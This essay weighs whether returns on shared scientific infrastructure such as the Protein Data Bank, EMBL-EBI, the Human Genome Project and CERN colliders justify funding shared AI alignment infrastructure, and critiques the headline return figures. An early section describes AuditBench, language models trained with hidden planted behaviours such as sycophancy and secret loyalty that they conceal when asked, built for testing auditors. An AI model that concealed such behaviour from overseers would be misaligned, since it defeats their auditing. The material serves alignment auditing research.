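# Returns to Shared Scientific Infrastructure as a Precedent for Funding AI Alignment Research

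## The argument from past scientific infrastructure to alignment funding

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It is part of AI safety, which also covers standards, regulation and how organisations manage risk. Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that between 30 and 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. Together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Hazell expected the total to pass $1 billion soon.

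Funders of alignment research commonly pay a single team to pursue its own idea. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched, works this way. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, said the fund had over £15 million and that researchers could apply for up to £1 million per project.

Funders can also pay for shared scientific infrastructure, meaning datasets, instruments, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems or methods) and facilities that serve many research groups instead of answering one group's question. People who favour this option often cite examples from other sciences, such as the Protein Data Bank (a public archive of protein structures), the Human Genome Project, or CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. They argue that shared tools brought large benefits in those fields and so should benefit alignment too.

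### What alignment infrastructure consists of

Some shared infrastructure for alignment research consists of collections of known failures. Researchers can't tell how well a method finds hidden faults by testing it on a model whose faults are unknown, so they plant faults in models. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering deference to the user or a secret loyalty to a particular country. The models do not disclose the behaviour when asked. An auditor tries to identify it, and the developers' record shows whether the auditor is right.

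The developers tried this with an automated investigator. It did best with tools that only send prompts and read the replies, although tools that inspect the model's internals sometimes helped. Success also varied a great deal with how the developers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. A good score on planted faults may therefore be weak evidence that an investigator can find faults that arise by accident.

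Test environments are simulated tasks or settings in which researchers watch what a model does, for instance when it has a chance to deceive its overseers. The AI Security Institute has asked for datasets of realistic proxies for future problems, such as those that might arise when AI systems carry out research. It wants problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse, so progress would have to come from something other than building bigger models.

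Evaluation software runs tests of this kind and records the results in a common format. Examples are Inspect, from the UK institute, and Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies both as tools that rival states could probably share without revealing sensitive information.

Access to model internals is harder to provide. The internals are a model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it runs. Companies keep the weights of many leading models secret. Anyone may download an open-weight model, but running the largest ones takes expensive hardware and considerable engineering. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) examined 184 papers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside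 models. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, although open-weight models that scored above 70% were available. In response, the team built the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that hosts large models and runs outside researchers' experiments on them.

The last resource is computing time. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do alignment work that depends on the most advanced models and large amounts of computing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists pooled computing among the resources AI companies could share, partly to support smaller labs. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, already runs a small shared cluster and reports that the cluster has supported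 about 350 researchers and 109 papers.

An ordinary grant of £1 million could pay one team to develop a new way of detecting deception in AI systems, which might or might not work. A funder could instead spend the £1 million on a shared set of models with planted deception. This would not produce a detection method, but every team that has one could test it on the same models and compare scores. The set's value is the total benefit to its users, so it is worth nothing if no one uses it.

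Reuse can also bring costs down. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne propose publicly funded maps of the brain's wiring as a resource for alignment. They expect each further map to cost less because the same robotic imaging line can produce it. *From a grants economy to a gifts economy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where donors and researchers discuss charitable spending, argues that a single well-chosen tool serves thousands of people on projects that the funder never imagined. That figure looks optimistic for alignment research, where one of the existing clusters has only hundreds of users.

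Economics gives a standard reason to think that researchers build too little shared infrastructure on their own. Open datasets and benchmarks are public goods, which help a whole field but often bring no special benefit to the team that made them. Renaissance Philanthropy, in *Common task method*, adds that researchers plan around the grants they can get. They ask what dataset they could make for $500,000 to $1 million, and seldom ask which dataset would transform their field at any price. *Race to the Top* applied similar reasoning to AI safety, where benchmarks were still rare, and warned that good ones would not appear fast enough by default. This gives funders a reason to consider infrastructure, but it doesn't establish how large the returns would be.

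### The argument in four steps

For an estimate of the payoff, advocates turn to precedent. They seldom set the argument out in full. Written down, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Shared infrastructure in other sciences returned far more than it cost.
2. It did so because certain conditions held.
3. Alignment research meets those conditions.
4. So funders of alignment infrastructure should expect similar returns.

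Premise 1 fails if the well-known estimates of returns are too high or if the well-known projects were unusually successful. A return is the gain over what would have happened without the funding. If a company would have produced the same data two years later, the public project's return is two years of earlier access, plus any benefit from openness, and not the whole value of the data. Some well-known figures do not measure a gain at all. Renaissance Philanthropy cites an expert estimate that recreating the Protein Data Bank would cost $15 billion, but the archive's users may have gained much more or much less than that. People who argue from precedent also tend to choose famous projects, which leaves out databases that nobody used.

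Premise 2 fails if unsuccessful projects met the same conditions, or if most of the gains came from a few strokes of luck. Renaissance Philanthropy states an unusually definite version of the premise. It attributes the success of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, to what the linguist Mark Liberman calls the common task method. The method needs a formally defined task, a high-quality public dataset, a numerical measure of success, and a leaderboard that ranks the competing methods. The biologist Erika DeBenedictis would add the ability to generate new data on demand. Renaissance Philanthropy supports its explanation by quoting the statistician David Donoho, who observed that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that used this approach systematically. The observation is suggestive, but fields with clear tasks and easy scoring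 may have been easier even without a leaderboard.

Premise 3 fails if alignment lacks even one condition that the earlier successes required. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes alignment as an "evidence-of-absence problem": researchers have to justify, with very high confidence, that no unacceptable failure will occur. Biologists can check a predicted protein structure against a measured one, but no comparable measurement yields a complete list of the ways a model might fail. Planting faults in a model gives researchers known answers to check against, but only for the faults they thought to plant.

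The conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true. Past returns are averages over whole projects, but a funder needs to know what additional money would achieve. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* concedes that new shared infrastructure might add very little, because so much infrastructure for AI research already exists and more keeps being added. Research may also not be the main constraint. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the website LessWrong, holds that the main bottleneck in AI safety is enforcement and political will, and would put effort into a treaty and an inspection agency instead. The post presents this as a starting assumption, so it won't persuade a reader who thinks the technical problems are still unsolved and urgent. But the argument from precedent also needs an assumption, that better research tools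 would change how safe AI systems turn out to be.

### Seven candidate conditions

Premises 2 and 3 are empty without a list of conditions. These seven are the candidates:

1. A checkable answer key: an independent record of the right answers (often called ground truth) lets anyone score a result.
2. A fixed target: the object of study stays the same for long enough to build the infrastructure and use it.
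3. Sharing: a rule or an incentive makes researchers and companies contribute their data or tools.
4. Complementary inputs: users have the other things they need, such as computing power and training.
5. Upkeep funding: someone pays to run, curate and update the infrastructure after it opens.
6. Returns that reach the intended purpose: the benefits go where the funder meant them to go.
7. A short enough payoff lag: the main benefit arrives while there is still time to use it.

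The sixth condition is stricter for alignment than for most science. A government that pays for a telescope can count an unplanned use of the data as a bonus, but an alignment funder has to worry about capability spillover, the use of alignment infrastructure to make AI systems more powerful rather than safer. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* compares interpretability to the space race, in which the technology for landing on a chosen part of the moon could also be used to hit a chosen city. The post suggests that partly understanding the inner workings of a neural network is the kind of advance that helps AI companies find improvements to their models. The analogy shows how spillover could happen but doesn't measure how much has occurred.

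The seventh condition matters because AI is advancing quickly. In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, the Federation of American Scientists gives forecasts that researchers will need 5 to 10 years to reliably understand model internals and that human-level general systems could arrive as early as 2027. Both are guesses by people close to the field, but if they are even roughly right, a facility that takes a decade to prove its worth would arrive late.

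### Who has drawn the comparison

Much of the public use of these precedents is loose. Salon (2023) ran an article that named the Apollo programme, the Human Genome Project and CERN, among other large projects, as inspiration for work on AI safety. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) is more specific. It proposes a US government project with five functions:

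- coordinating the leading AI companies
- building secure government data centres with no connection to outside networks
- compelling the companies to collaborate on safety research
- giving outside scientists testbeds for studying the internals of large models
- providing a cloud platform on which the government can train its own models

The testbeds are shared infrastructure in the sense used here, and the data centres partly are. The proposal puts the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at no more than $200 million, and the cost of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in present-day money. Those figures show that a government could afford the project, but not what return it would get. Under the plan, the government would also train models far more powerful than companies would then have found economical, to study the dangers early. This makes capability spillover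 a serious risk.

Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, asked the US government for sustained funding for NDIF and for computing reserved for interpretability research. As a precedent they cite biochemistry, which explained in detail what doctors had previously found by trial and error. They argue mainly from national competitiveness, so they count stronger AI products as a success. A funder who cares only about safety would need to adjust their estimate of the benefits before using it.

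Other writers have made a more careful comparison with "big science", a term Alvin Weinberg coined in 1961 for research that requires large resources and wide collaboration. In a top-down project, such as the Manhattan Project or the Human Genome Project, a government sets a narrow goal and gathers the talent to reach it. In a bottom-up project, such as a telescope or CERN, scientists jointly ask governments to pay for equipment that no single group can afford. In these writers' view, AI safety lacks central infrastructure, an agreed goal and a foundational science of its own.

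The big-science case favours the bottom-up route but concedes that the top-down one is more likely, since a serious accident or rivalry between states could set it off. The concern is that a government would choose too narrow a goal while many of the risks are still unknown. The preferred model is a facility that grows out of small collaborations between disciplines, where researchers apply to run experiments and each experiment is checked for its relevance to safety. This makes some sense because scientists who campaign for an instrument usually know how to use it, which helps with the fourth condition. The evidence for large payoffs is weaker. It includes the World Wide Web, which came out of CERN but was not the reason for building its particle accelerators. Such by-products show that big projects produce valuable things, but not that they can produce the particular result an alignment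 funder needs by a deadline.

The label "CERN for AI" covers several different plans. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* reports that the Simon Institute counted 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label, some for testing models and others for building them. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* argues for the idea on the grounds that no single European government or company can afford to compete in large general-purpose models. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, supports the idea but admits that it still lacks a detailed plan, particularly one that fits the interests of companies and states.

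The research commons is a smaller proposal that would avoid most of the selection involved in a facility like CERN. *From a grants economy to a gifts economy* describes a scheme resembling a tool library, in which funders buy specialised models and other expensive resources for members to borrow, renew or queue for. A 2026 follow-up by the same author, *What research commons can learn from UBI*, compares the scheme to a universal basic income, a cash payment to everyone regardless of need. Researchers would get computing time, datasets and models without submitting a proposal. The post cites a 2018 survey in which lead researchers spent 16% of their time preparing proposals and a further 6.3% on administration before an award. A commons would recover only part of that time, because the author intends it to supplement grants.

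A commenter objected that if funders give away a substantial amount without any gate, almost all of it will go to projects they would not approve of. The commenter added that a basic income does have a gate, because each person gets a small, fixed amount. The author accepted much of this, replying that a limit per person might keep anyone from getting enough computing to do harm but would not stop most of it from going to work unrelated to safety. The author therefore added a second gate, which restricts the type of work, but still opposed any committee that ranks projects by merit.

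That second gate requires some of the judgement that the commons was meant to avoid. Someone has to decide whether a study of how a model stores facts counts as safety research, when the same study might help a company build a stronger model. The Protein Data Bank could offer open access because unplanned uses were usually welcome, but an unplanned use of an alignment commons may be harmful.

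## What the headline returns measure

The first premise of the argument from precedent, that shared infrastructure returned far more than it cost, depends on a few published figures. One estimate puts the benefits of the US centre of the Protein Data Bank at 800 times its running costs, and another puts the return on the Human Genome Project at $141 for every federal dollar. These figures aren't comparable because they measure different things, and neither measures net benefit.

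Open data is hard to value because it has no price. Analysts have to use substitutes, and six are common:

| Measure | How analysts calculate it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement cost | The price of producing the data again | How much work went into the data |
| Value of users' time | Hours spent using the resource, times an hourly wage | That users think the resource is worth their time |
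| Willingness to pay | The most that users say they would pay for access, times the number of users | Benefit to users, if people answer a hypothetical question accurately |
| Time saved | Hours users believe they would lose without the resource, times an hourly wage | Gains in productivity, if users can judge the alternative |
| Return on enabled research | The value of the research time that the resource frees or makes possible, times an average rate of return | Benefit to society, if the average rate applies |
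| Economic activity | Spending on the project and related industries, plus the further spending that follows | The size of an industry and its links to the rest of the economy |

### Replacement cost and users' time: the Protein Data Bank

In 2017 the Rutgers Office of Research Analytics estimated that replicating the Protein Data Bank would cost $12 billion. RCSB PDB's *Impact*, a web page from the archive's US centre, now puts the figure above $20 billion. The newer estimate is $100,000 multiplied by the number of structures, which is more than 200,000.

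The $12 billion replacement cost would be the same if nobody had ever used the structures in the archive. If the archive vanished and laboratories could quickly rebuild it, the loss would be at most that amount, so the figure is a good reason to keep backups. But it is a cost rather than a gain, and research funders would have paid for many of the underlying experiments even if the archive had never existed.

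The same 2017 analysis produced the more famous figure. Rutgers, the university that hosts the US centre, announced an "economic impact" of more than $5.5 billion a year, or 800 times the operating cost. The calculation was:

295,465 users × 6.8 hours a week × 47 weeks × $58.50 an hour ≈ $5.5 billion a year

Dividing by an operating cost of $6.9 million gives 800.

This method assumes that users value the archive at least as much as the time they spend on it, because they could spend that time working on something else. That is plausible, but the headline $5.5 billion is the value of the working hours users put in. The argument guarantees only that they got at least that much back, so the net gain it guarantees is zero. The real gain is probably large, but this method can't measure it. If a slower website made every task take 10% longer and users put up with the delay, the estimated impact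 would rise by about $550 million a year.

The inputs are also weak. The analysts borrowed key factors from a survey of another organisation, the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI). Frontier Economics' *Open Data* (2026) gives the average time spent in the institute's 2016 study as 6.8 hours a week across all of the institute's data. EMBL-EBI hosts about 30 resources, and in 2025 only 6% of respondents named its protein structure archive as the one they used most. People who visit the Protein Data Bank may well spend much less than 6.8 hours a week on it.

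The ratio of 800 counts the cost of running the archive but not the cost of producing the structures in it. Spread evenly over the 46 years from the archive's founding in 1971, $12 billion comes to about $260 million a year, and adding that to the operating cost would cut the ratio to about 20. This adjustment is rough, and it would be wrong to use it when deciding whether to keep an existing archive open, because the money for the experiments has already been spent. But the funder of a new alignment dataset would usually have to pay for making the data as well as hosting it, so the ratio of 800 is a poor guide to whether to fund one.

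### Four measures of one institute: EMBL-EBI

The Frontier Economics study is more careful, and it shows how much the choice of measure matters. EMBL-EBI commissioned it to update assessments that another consultancy, Charles Beagrie, had published in 2016 and 2021. Frontier Economics surveyed some users, multiplied their average answers by the estimated total number of users, and divided by the annual cost of about £110 million. That figure includes an allowance for partners' in-kind contributions but, as in the Rutgers study, excludes the cost of the research that produced the data.

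The number of users is itself an estimate. EMBL-EBI's logs recorded 41 million internet addresses in 2024. Frontier Economics divided this by 80, the ratio of addresses to users from a 2010 study of web traffic, and made small adjustments for shared addresses, other access routes and the growth of hybrid working. The result was 520,000 users. A 2020 study implies a ratio closer to 40, which would double the number of users and every estimate based on it. Frontier Economics takes this as evidence that its figures are conservative, but the difference between the two ratios also shows how uncertain those figures are.

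The survey drew 2,563 responses in June and July 2025, down from 5,662 for the 2021 assessment. Respondents were volunteers, and people who rely heavily on the data were probably more likely to take part. Frontier Economics found that respondents came from much the same countries as the users in the logs, but that doesn't show whether respondents used the data more than other users did.

**Willingness to pay.** Respondents stated the most they would pay each year to keep their access. The mean was £3,352, which gives £1.7 billion across all users, or 16 times the service's annual running cost. The median was £89. If every user valued access at that amount, the total would be about £46 million, less than half the running cost.

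The mean is the right average for estimating a total, since a few users may gain a great deal. But it makes the result depend on a small number of large answers among 761 usable ones. Of the people who explained their answer, 17% had guessed or had no clear basis for it, although excluding them raised the mean slightly. More than a third had limited their answer to what they or their employer could afford, so the estimate may be too low. The survey also asked how much people would have to receive to give up access for a year. The mean answer was £1 million and the median was £436. Across the two questions, estimates of the value of a year's access range from £89 to £1 million per person.

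**Users' time**, the measure that Rutgers used, was worth £5.8 billion at £46 an hour, or 53 times the cost. That was down from £6.7 billion in 2021, adjusted for inflation. Average use had fallen from 7.1 hours a week to 5.4. Users may have needed less time because access had become more efficient, found the data less valuable, gone back to the laboratory after the pandemic, or switched to other databases built on EMBL-EBI's data. The survey couldn't separate these explanations, and Frontier Economics calls the measure an imperfect proxy.

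Respondents estimated that access saved them 11 hours a week, up from about 9 in 2021. This gives a value of £11.8 billion, or 108 times the cost. A faster service would tend to raise this figure while lowering the value of users' time, so the two trends are compatible. But part of the increase may be due to wording, because earlier surveys asked for a percentage of the working day and Frontier Economics asked for hours.

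Time saved is the only one of these measures based on asking users directly what would have happened without the infrastructure. Among those who explained their answer, 27% could not or would not make an estimate and another 11% guessed. The question also concerns losing the service now, after researchers have organised their work around it. If EMBL-EBI had never existed, other institutions might have built some of the same databases, in which case the saving due to EMBL-EBI would be smaller.

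**Return on enabled research.** Frontier Economics combined the two time measures. It counted all of the time saved, plus the share of use time that it judged impossible without EMBL-EBI, and applied a 40% rate of return taken from earlier studies of research and development. The share was 67%, the proportion of respondents who said they could neither find nor recreate an equivalent of their most used resource:

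(£11.8 billion + 0.67 × £5.8 billion) × 0.40 ≈ £6.3 billion a year

The formula multiplies survey answers by an assumed rate, so it adds no new evidence that the research was valuable. It also treats researchers who could not have done a particular project as if they would have produced nothing, when most would have done other work with its own return. Frontier Economics then projected the £6.3 billion over 20 to 30 years and got a present value of £14 billion to £44 billion. The range comes from different assumptions about how long research stays useful and how quickly it loses value.

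The four results overlap, so adding them would count the same benefits more than once. All four exceed the running cost, which makes a reasonable case for keeping EMBL-EBI open but is much weaker evidence for any particular ratio of benefits to cost.

### Economic activity: the Human Genome Project

The figure of 141 to 1 comes from the US research organisation Battelle (2011), which estimated that sequencing the human genome, and the research and industry that followed, generated $796 billion of economic output in the United States between 1988 and 2010. Battelle divided this by the $5.6 billion (in 2010 dollars) that the federal government had spent on the Human Genome Project.

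Battelle used an input-output model, which represents how much each industry buys from the others. According to Gitlin, a policy analyst at the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the analysts first entered direct activity, meaning federal spending on genomics and the genomics business of companies in six sectors, including testing, instruments and pharmaceuticals. The model then added indirect effects, which are the sales of those companies' suppliers, and induced effects, which are the sales that result when suppliers and employees spend their income.

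In Battelle's results, each of the three parts came to about $265 billion, so each dollar of direct activity added about three dollars to the total, regardless of what it bought. A genome project that failed to sequence anything would also have shown a positive impact, because its budget would still have paid scientists who spent their salaries on things like rent and food.

This was the main complaint of the economists Drake interviewed for *What is the Human Genome Worth?* in *Nature*. Bruce Weinberg of Ohio State University considered the study conventional and reasonably done for its type, but said the people who sequenced the genome should be counted as a cost rather than a benefit. The model also doesn't subtract what the same people and money could have produced elsewhere. Martin Grueber, who co-wrote the study at Battelle, acknowledged that taxpayers could have kept the money and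 said his team had not entered into that discussion.

The ratio's numerator also includes the effects of federal genomics spending after the project ended, but its denominator leaves that spending out. Including it brings Battelle's total for federal investment to $12.8 billion and reduces the ratio to about 62 to 1.

Output is also a gross figure. If a chemical company sells a reagent to a testing laboratory, output counts the reagent twice, once when it is sold and again in the price of the test. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only the value added at each stage. Battelle's *Impact of Genomics on the US Economy* (2013) gives $65 billion of output for 2012 but only $31 billion of GDP. If the same proportion held for the whole period, the return measured in GDP would be about 30 to 1.

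The 2013 update raised the total to $965 billion and the ratio to 178 to 1. Fierce Biotech's *Report stirs debate over the true impact of the genomics revolution* gives the full federal bill by then as $14.5 billion, which would make the ratio about 67 to 1. Even that ratio would credit federal money with the whole industry, although private companies also invested in genomics. One of them, Celera Genomics, produced its own draft of the human genome alongside the public project. Cossins, in *Genomics Investment Boosts US Economy*, reported the objection that the update ignored other sources of investment and so attributed too much to the government. The economist Julia Lane called the update's numbers "ridiculous".

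Both sponsors had an interest in a high figure. The Life Technologies Foundation, linked to a company that sold gene-sequencing equipment, paid for the 2011 study. United for Medical Research, which campaigns for more federal funding of medical research, commissioned the update.

Battelle's defenders made some fair points. Greg Lucier, then chief executive of Life Technologies, called the method conservative, and Grueber argued that an input-output model was the best way to get an overall picture of such a diffuse project. Battelle warned that economic impact may not be the best measure of a programme's success and should rarely be the only one. It also calculated that federal taxes from the direct activity alone had slightly exceeded the $12.8 billion investment. The tax figure has the same weakness as the ratio, because many of the people and companies would otherwise have paid taxes on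 other work.

The genome project may still have been a good investment despite this criticism. Weinberg called its value unquestionable but hard to express in dollars. An input-output model leaves out most of the value of better medical treatment, so the true return could be higher than any of these ratios. But 141 to 1 is not an estimate of that return, although the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project* website still presents it as one.

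### Comparing research with and without the infrastructure

A stronger study would compare science that had the infrastructure with similar science that did not. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, made this comparison for biological resource centres, which store living materials such as cell lines, check their identity, and distribute them to researchers. Checking matters because cell lines get mixed up. Dozens of lines that laboratories used in the 1970s turned out to be contaminated with HeLa, a vigorous cell line.

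Papers whose materials are in a resource centre receive many citations, but the centres may simply hold the most important materials, whose papers would have been highly cited anyway. Furman and Stern therefore needed materials that had entered a centre for reasons unrelated to their importance. They found three collections that had moved to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest centre in the world. Two moved because their host institutions, the Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering, were short of money, and the third moved because the scientist in charge changed jobs. Furman and Stern matched each of the 108 papers linked to these collections with a similar paper, usually the most closely related one from the same journal and year.

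They then compared the change in citations to the two groups, a method called differences-in-differences. In simplified form:

boost = (citations after ÷ citations before, for deposited papers) ÷ (the same ratio for matched papers) − 1

Suppose a paper received 10 citations a year before its material moved and 12 afterwards, while its match fell from 5 to 3. The match lost 40%, as ageing papers often do, and the same decline would have taken the first paper to 6. It received twice that, a boost of 100%. The full statistical model made this kind of comparison for all the papers at once, adjusting for age and calendar year. It treated the years around each transfer separately, because news of the move and processing delays made it unclear when the transfer took effect.

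The deposit raised citations by an estimated 57% to 135%, depending on the version of the model. In one version, the deposited papers received 112% more citations than their matches for reasons unrelated to the deposit, and the deposit then added just over 70%. A simple comparison after the move would have attributed both differences to the resource centre.

Furman and Stern found no clear upward trend in citations to the deposited papers in the nine years before the transfer, so the move doesn't seem to have followed a rise in interest. The boost remained when they dropped the matched papers and relied only on differences in timing. If scientists had merely switched from one paper or cell line to a close substitute, related papers by the same authors should have lost citations, but they gained them. This makes substitution within a laboratory's own work unlikely, though scientists could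 still have switched from materials made elsewhere.

The study has a narrower scope than the headline figures. It covers 108 papers, nearly all from two collections that moved in the early 1980s, and it measures citations instead of health or income. Researchers could already request the materials from the smaller collections, so the increase in citations reflects better checking, storage and access, not the value of creating the materials. The nearest equivalent in alignment research would be paying a professional team to maintain and distribute test models that one laboratory had already built. A funder could plan the comparison in advance by giving a randomly chosen half of the applicants access first.

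Furman and Stern also suggested that expanding resource centres might do more for research than funding additional projects. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports their admittedly rough estimate that the centres cut the cost per citation by a factor of 10. For alignment, cost per citation would be a risky basis for that choice, since one paper that correctly identifies a dangerous failure could matter more than a hundred well-cited papers that miss it.

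## Social cost-benefit analysis of colliders and synchrotrons

The headline figures for the Protein Data Bank and the Human Genome Project either leave out much of the cost or count spending as a benefit. Economists who study particle colliders have tried to avoid both mistakes by using social cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's benefits to everyone in society and subtracts its costs. Governments have long used the method for transport, energy and water projects.

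A collider accelerates particles to almost the speed of light and makes them collide so that physicists can study the structure of matter. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 using the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring at CERN. *The Evaluation of Research Infrastructures* (Florio and Sirtori, 2014) proposed a general framework for valuing scientific facilities. *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* (Florio, Forte and Sirtori, 2016) applied that framework to the LHC, which is a hard test of it because nobody can foresee a practical use for the physics.

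### The model

The model calculates a net present value:

net present value = sum over all years of [(benefits in year t − costs in year t) ÷ (1 + r)^t] + value of discovery to the public

Here r is the discount rate, which Florio and colleagues set at 3%, and t counts years from 2013. A benefit of €100 million in 2033 therefore counts as €55 million, while €100 million spent in 1993 counts as €181 million. A project passes the test if its net present value is above zero.

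The LHC cost €13.5 billion from 1993 to 2025, excluding the eventual cost of dismantling the machine and the salaries of the scientists who use it. Florio and colleagues assumed that papers by the LHC's own scientists were worth exactly what the scientists were paid for the time spent producing them, so the two amounts cancel out. This assumption simplifies the analysis, but it rules out the possibility that the research was worth much more or much less than the salaries.

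The benefits came to €16.4 billion:

| Benefit | What the economists measured | € billion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Extra lifetime earnings of early-career researchers | 5.5 | 34% |
| Free software | Costs that outside users avoided | 3.3 | 20% |
| Discovery | What the public would pay for new knowledge | 3.2 | 20% |
| Culture | Time and money that people spent on visits, websites and news | 2.1 | 13% |
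| Suppliers | Extra profits from sales to other customers | 2.0 | 12% |
| Publications | Outside scientists' papers that build on LHC papers, plus citations and downloads | 0.3 | 2% |

To value the training the LHC provides, Florio and colleagues estimated that 36,800 students and postdoctoral researchers would train there by 2025. They surveyed 384 current and former students about the effect on their salaries, and those who already had jobs estimated an average gain of 9.3%. The economists added 2.5 percentage points because some trainees move into better-paid industries, and applied the total of 11.8% to a 40-year career.

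To value discovery, the economists asked 1,027 university students in four countries whether they would pay €0, €0.50, €1 or €2 a year for 30 years, and 73% said they would pay something. The economists extended the answers to graduates in the countries that support CERN and assumed that everyone else would pay nothing. That assumption and the €2 ceiling probably make the €3.2 billion estimate too low. But the economists also added up the 30 payments without discounting them, and a 3% discount rate would cut the estimate by about a third.

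The cultural benefits include the two minutes that perhaps half a billion people each spend on major LHC news, valued at about €17 an hour. This estimate has the same weakness as the estimate of the value of users' time at the Protein Data Bank.

The table excludes practical uses of the physics itself. Satellite navigation relies on Einstein's theories of relativity, but nobody could have estimated the value of that use when he published them. Florio and colleagues therefore set the value of unpredictable applications to zero. This keeps speculation out of the total, but the true return could be far higher.

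Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the economists gave 19 of them a range of values, usually with a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which picked a random value for each from its range and calculated the net present value, 10,000 times. Benefits exceeded costs in about 90% of the runs. The expected net present value was €2.9 billion, with a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.2 and a rate of return of 4.7% a year. This return is far below the 40% that Frontier Economics assumed for EMBL-EBI, but that figure includes the value of what researchers discover.

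The 90% figure accounts only for uncertainty within the chosen ranges. If LHC students earn more mainly because they were already unusually able, all 10,000 runs overstate the benefit of training.

### How much depends on training, software and suppliers

The LHC would fail the test if its benefits were 18% lower, so the result depends heavily on the estimates for the larger items. Florio and colleagues acknowledge that they would ideally have compared former LHC students with similar people who trained elsewhere, but most of the students had arrived too recently. They also attribute part of the salary gain to CERN's reputation. A good reputation helps a physicist get a job, but society gains nothing if it only puts her ahead of an equally skilled applicant. If the true salary gain were about 5.6% instead of 11.8%, the LHC's expected net value would be zero.

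The software estimate is weaker. Most of it comes from GEANT4, a program that simulates how particles pass through matter, which had cost about €35 million to develop by 2013. About 50 research centres, space agencies and companies routinely used it. Florio and colleagues valued it at €2.8 billion, based on what these organisations would have had to spend to develop an equivalent. That is almost as much as the LHC's entire expected net value. It is hard to believe that dozens of organisations would each have paid tens of millions of euros for much the same program, rather than sharing the cost or doing without.

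To estimate the benefit to suppliers, the economists relied on surveys from the 1970s onward in which companies were asked how much additional business they owed to their CERN contracts, including any cost savings. Schmied in 1975 and Bianchi-Streit and colleagues in 1984 estimated the gain at about three times the value of the contract, while a later survey by Schmied produced an estimate of 1.2 times. Florio and colleagues used a ratio of 3, applied it only to high-technology orders, and counted only the profit on the extra sales, at a margin of about 13%. They therefore counted about €0.39 of benefit for each euro of high-technology orders.

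That is a cautious way to use the surveys, but the companies had to guess how they would have done without CERN, and some of their extra sales may have come at the expense of competitors. Other technical spending seems to bring similar gains. Surveys of the European Space Agency's suppliers gave ratios between 1.5 and 4.5, so a government that wants more capable manufacturers could also get them by buying satellites.

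### The high-luminosity upgrade

*Projecting the socio-economic impact of a Big Science Center* (Bastianin, Del Bo and colleagues, 2022) applied the model to an LHC upgrade that will produce five to seven times as many collisions. It compared the upgraded machine with an LHC that stops taking data after 2031. The additional benefits were 1.8 times the additional costs. Training accounted for 40% of the additional benefits and suppliers for another 29%.

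The simulation gave a 94% probability that the benefits of the whole LHC programme from 1993, including the upgrade, would exceed its costs. This figure does not apply to the upgrade alone. The probability fell to 80% when costs were assumed to be 11% higher than planned. That overrun is mild compared with that of the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, whose estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion to $11 billion before Congress cancelled it.

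The gain to suppliers was again very uncertain. Bastianin and colleagues drew each supplier gain from a distribution in which about one value in ten would have been a loss, but they cut the distribution off at zero. Even so, the plausible range for the total extended almost to zero.

### The Future Circular Collider

CERN hopes to follow the LHC with the Future Circular Collider, in a tunnel nearly 91 kilometres long. *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (Benedikt, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the first machine in the tunnel would bring CHF 24.0 billion in benefits and cost CHF 20.0 billion, after discounting at 2.8%. The benefit-cost ratio is 1.2, the same as for the LHC. The analysis is in some ways stricter than the LHC's, because it includes scientists' salaries and environmental damage and leaves the public's willingness to pay out of the main result.

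In other ways it is more generous. Suppliers' gains make up 40% of the benefits, compared with 12% in the LHC study. Benedikt and colleagues applied what they call a profit multiplier of 3.06 to high-technology purchases. This is suspiciously close to the ratio of 3 in the older surveys, which measured sales and savings. If the new multiplier also measures sales, the estimate of suppliers' gains is several times too high and the project doesn't break even.

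Software provides another CHF 4.4 billion, which is more than the project's whole net value of CHF 4.0 billion. Benedikt and colleagues based this estimate on the record of detector-simulation software, again assuming that each outside user avoids the cost of producing its own. For training, they used a salary gain of 2% to 10%. The LHC would just break even at 5.6%, well inside that range.

The study used a single discount rate and no simulation. Benedikt and colleagues say they ended the analysis once they were confident the project would break even. Stopping there left out some possible benefits, but it also made them less likely to find evidence against that conclusion. Their range for construction costs extends to 20% above the estimate, and an overrun of that size would halve the net value.

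Florio contributed to all three studies, so the similar ratios for the three projects are not independent confirmation. CERN has a direct interest in the result, and its staff co-wrote the full economic assessment, *Socio-economic impacts of the lepton collider-based research infrastructure* (2025). CERN's *Impact Future Circular Collider* (2026) presents the net gain as holding even under conservative assumptions. It also advertises 800,000 person-years of employment, although labour is a cost, as critics of Battelle's genome study pointed out.

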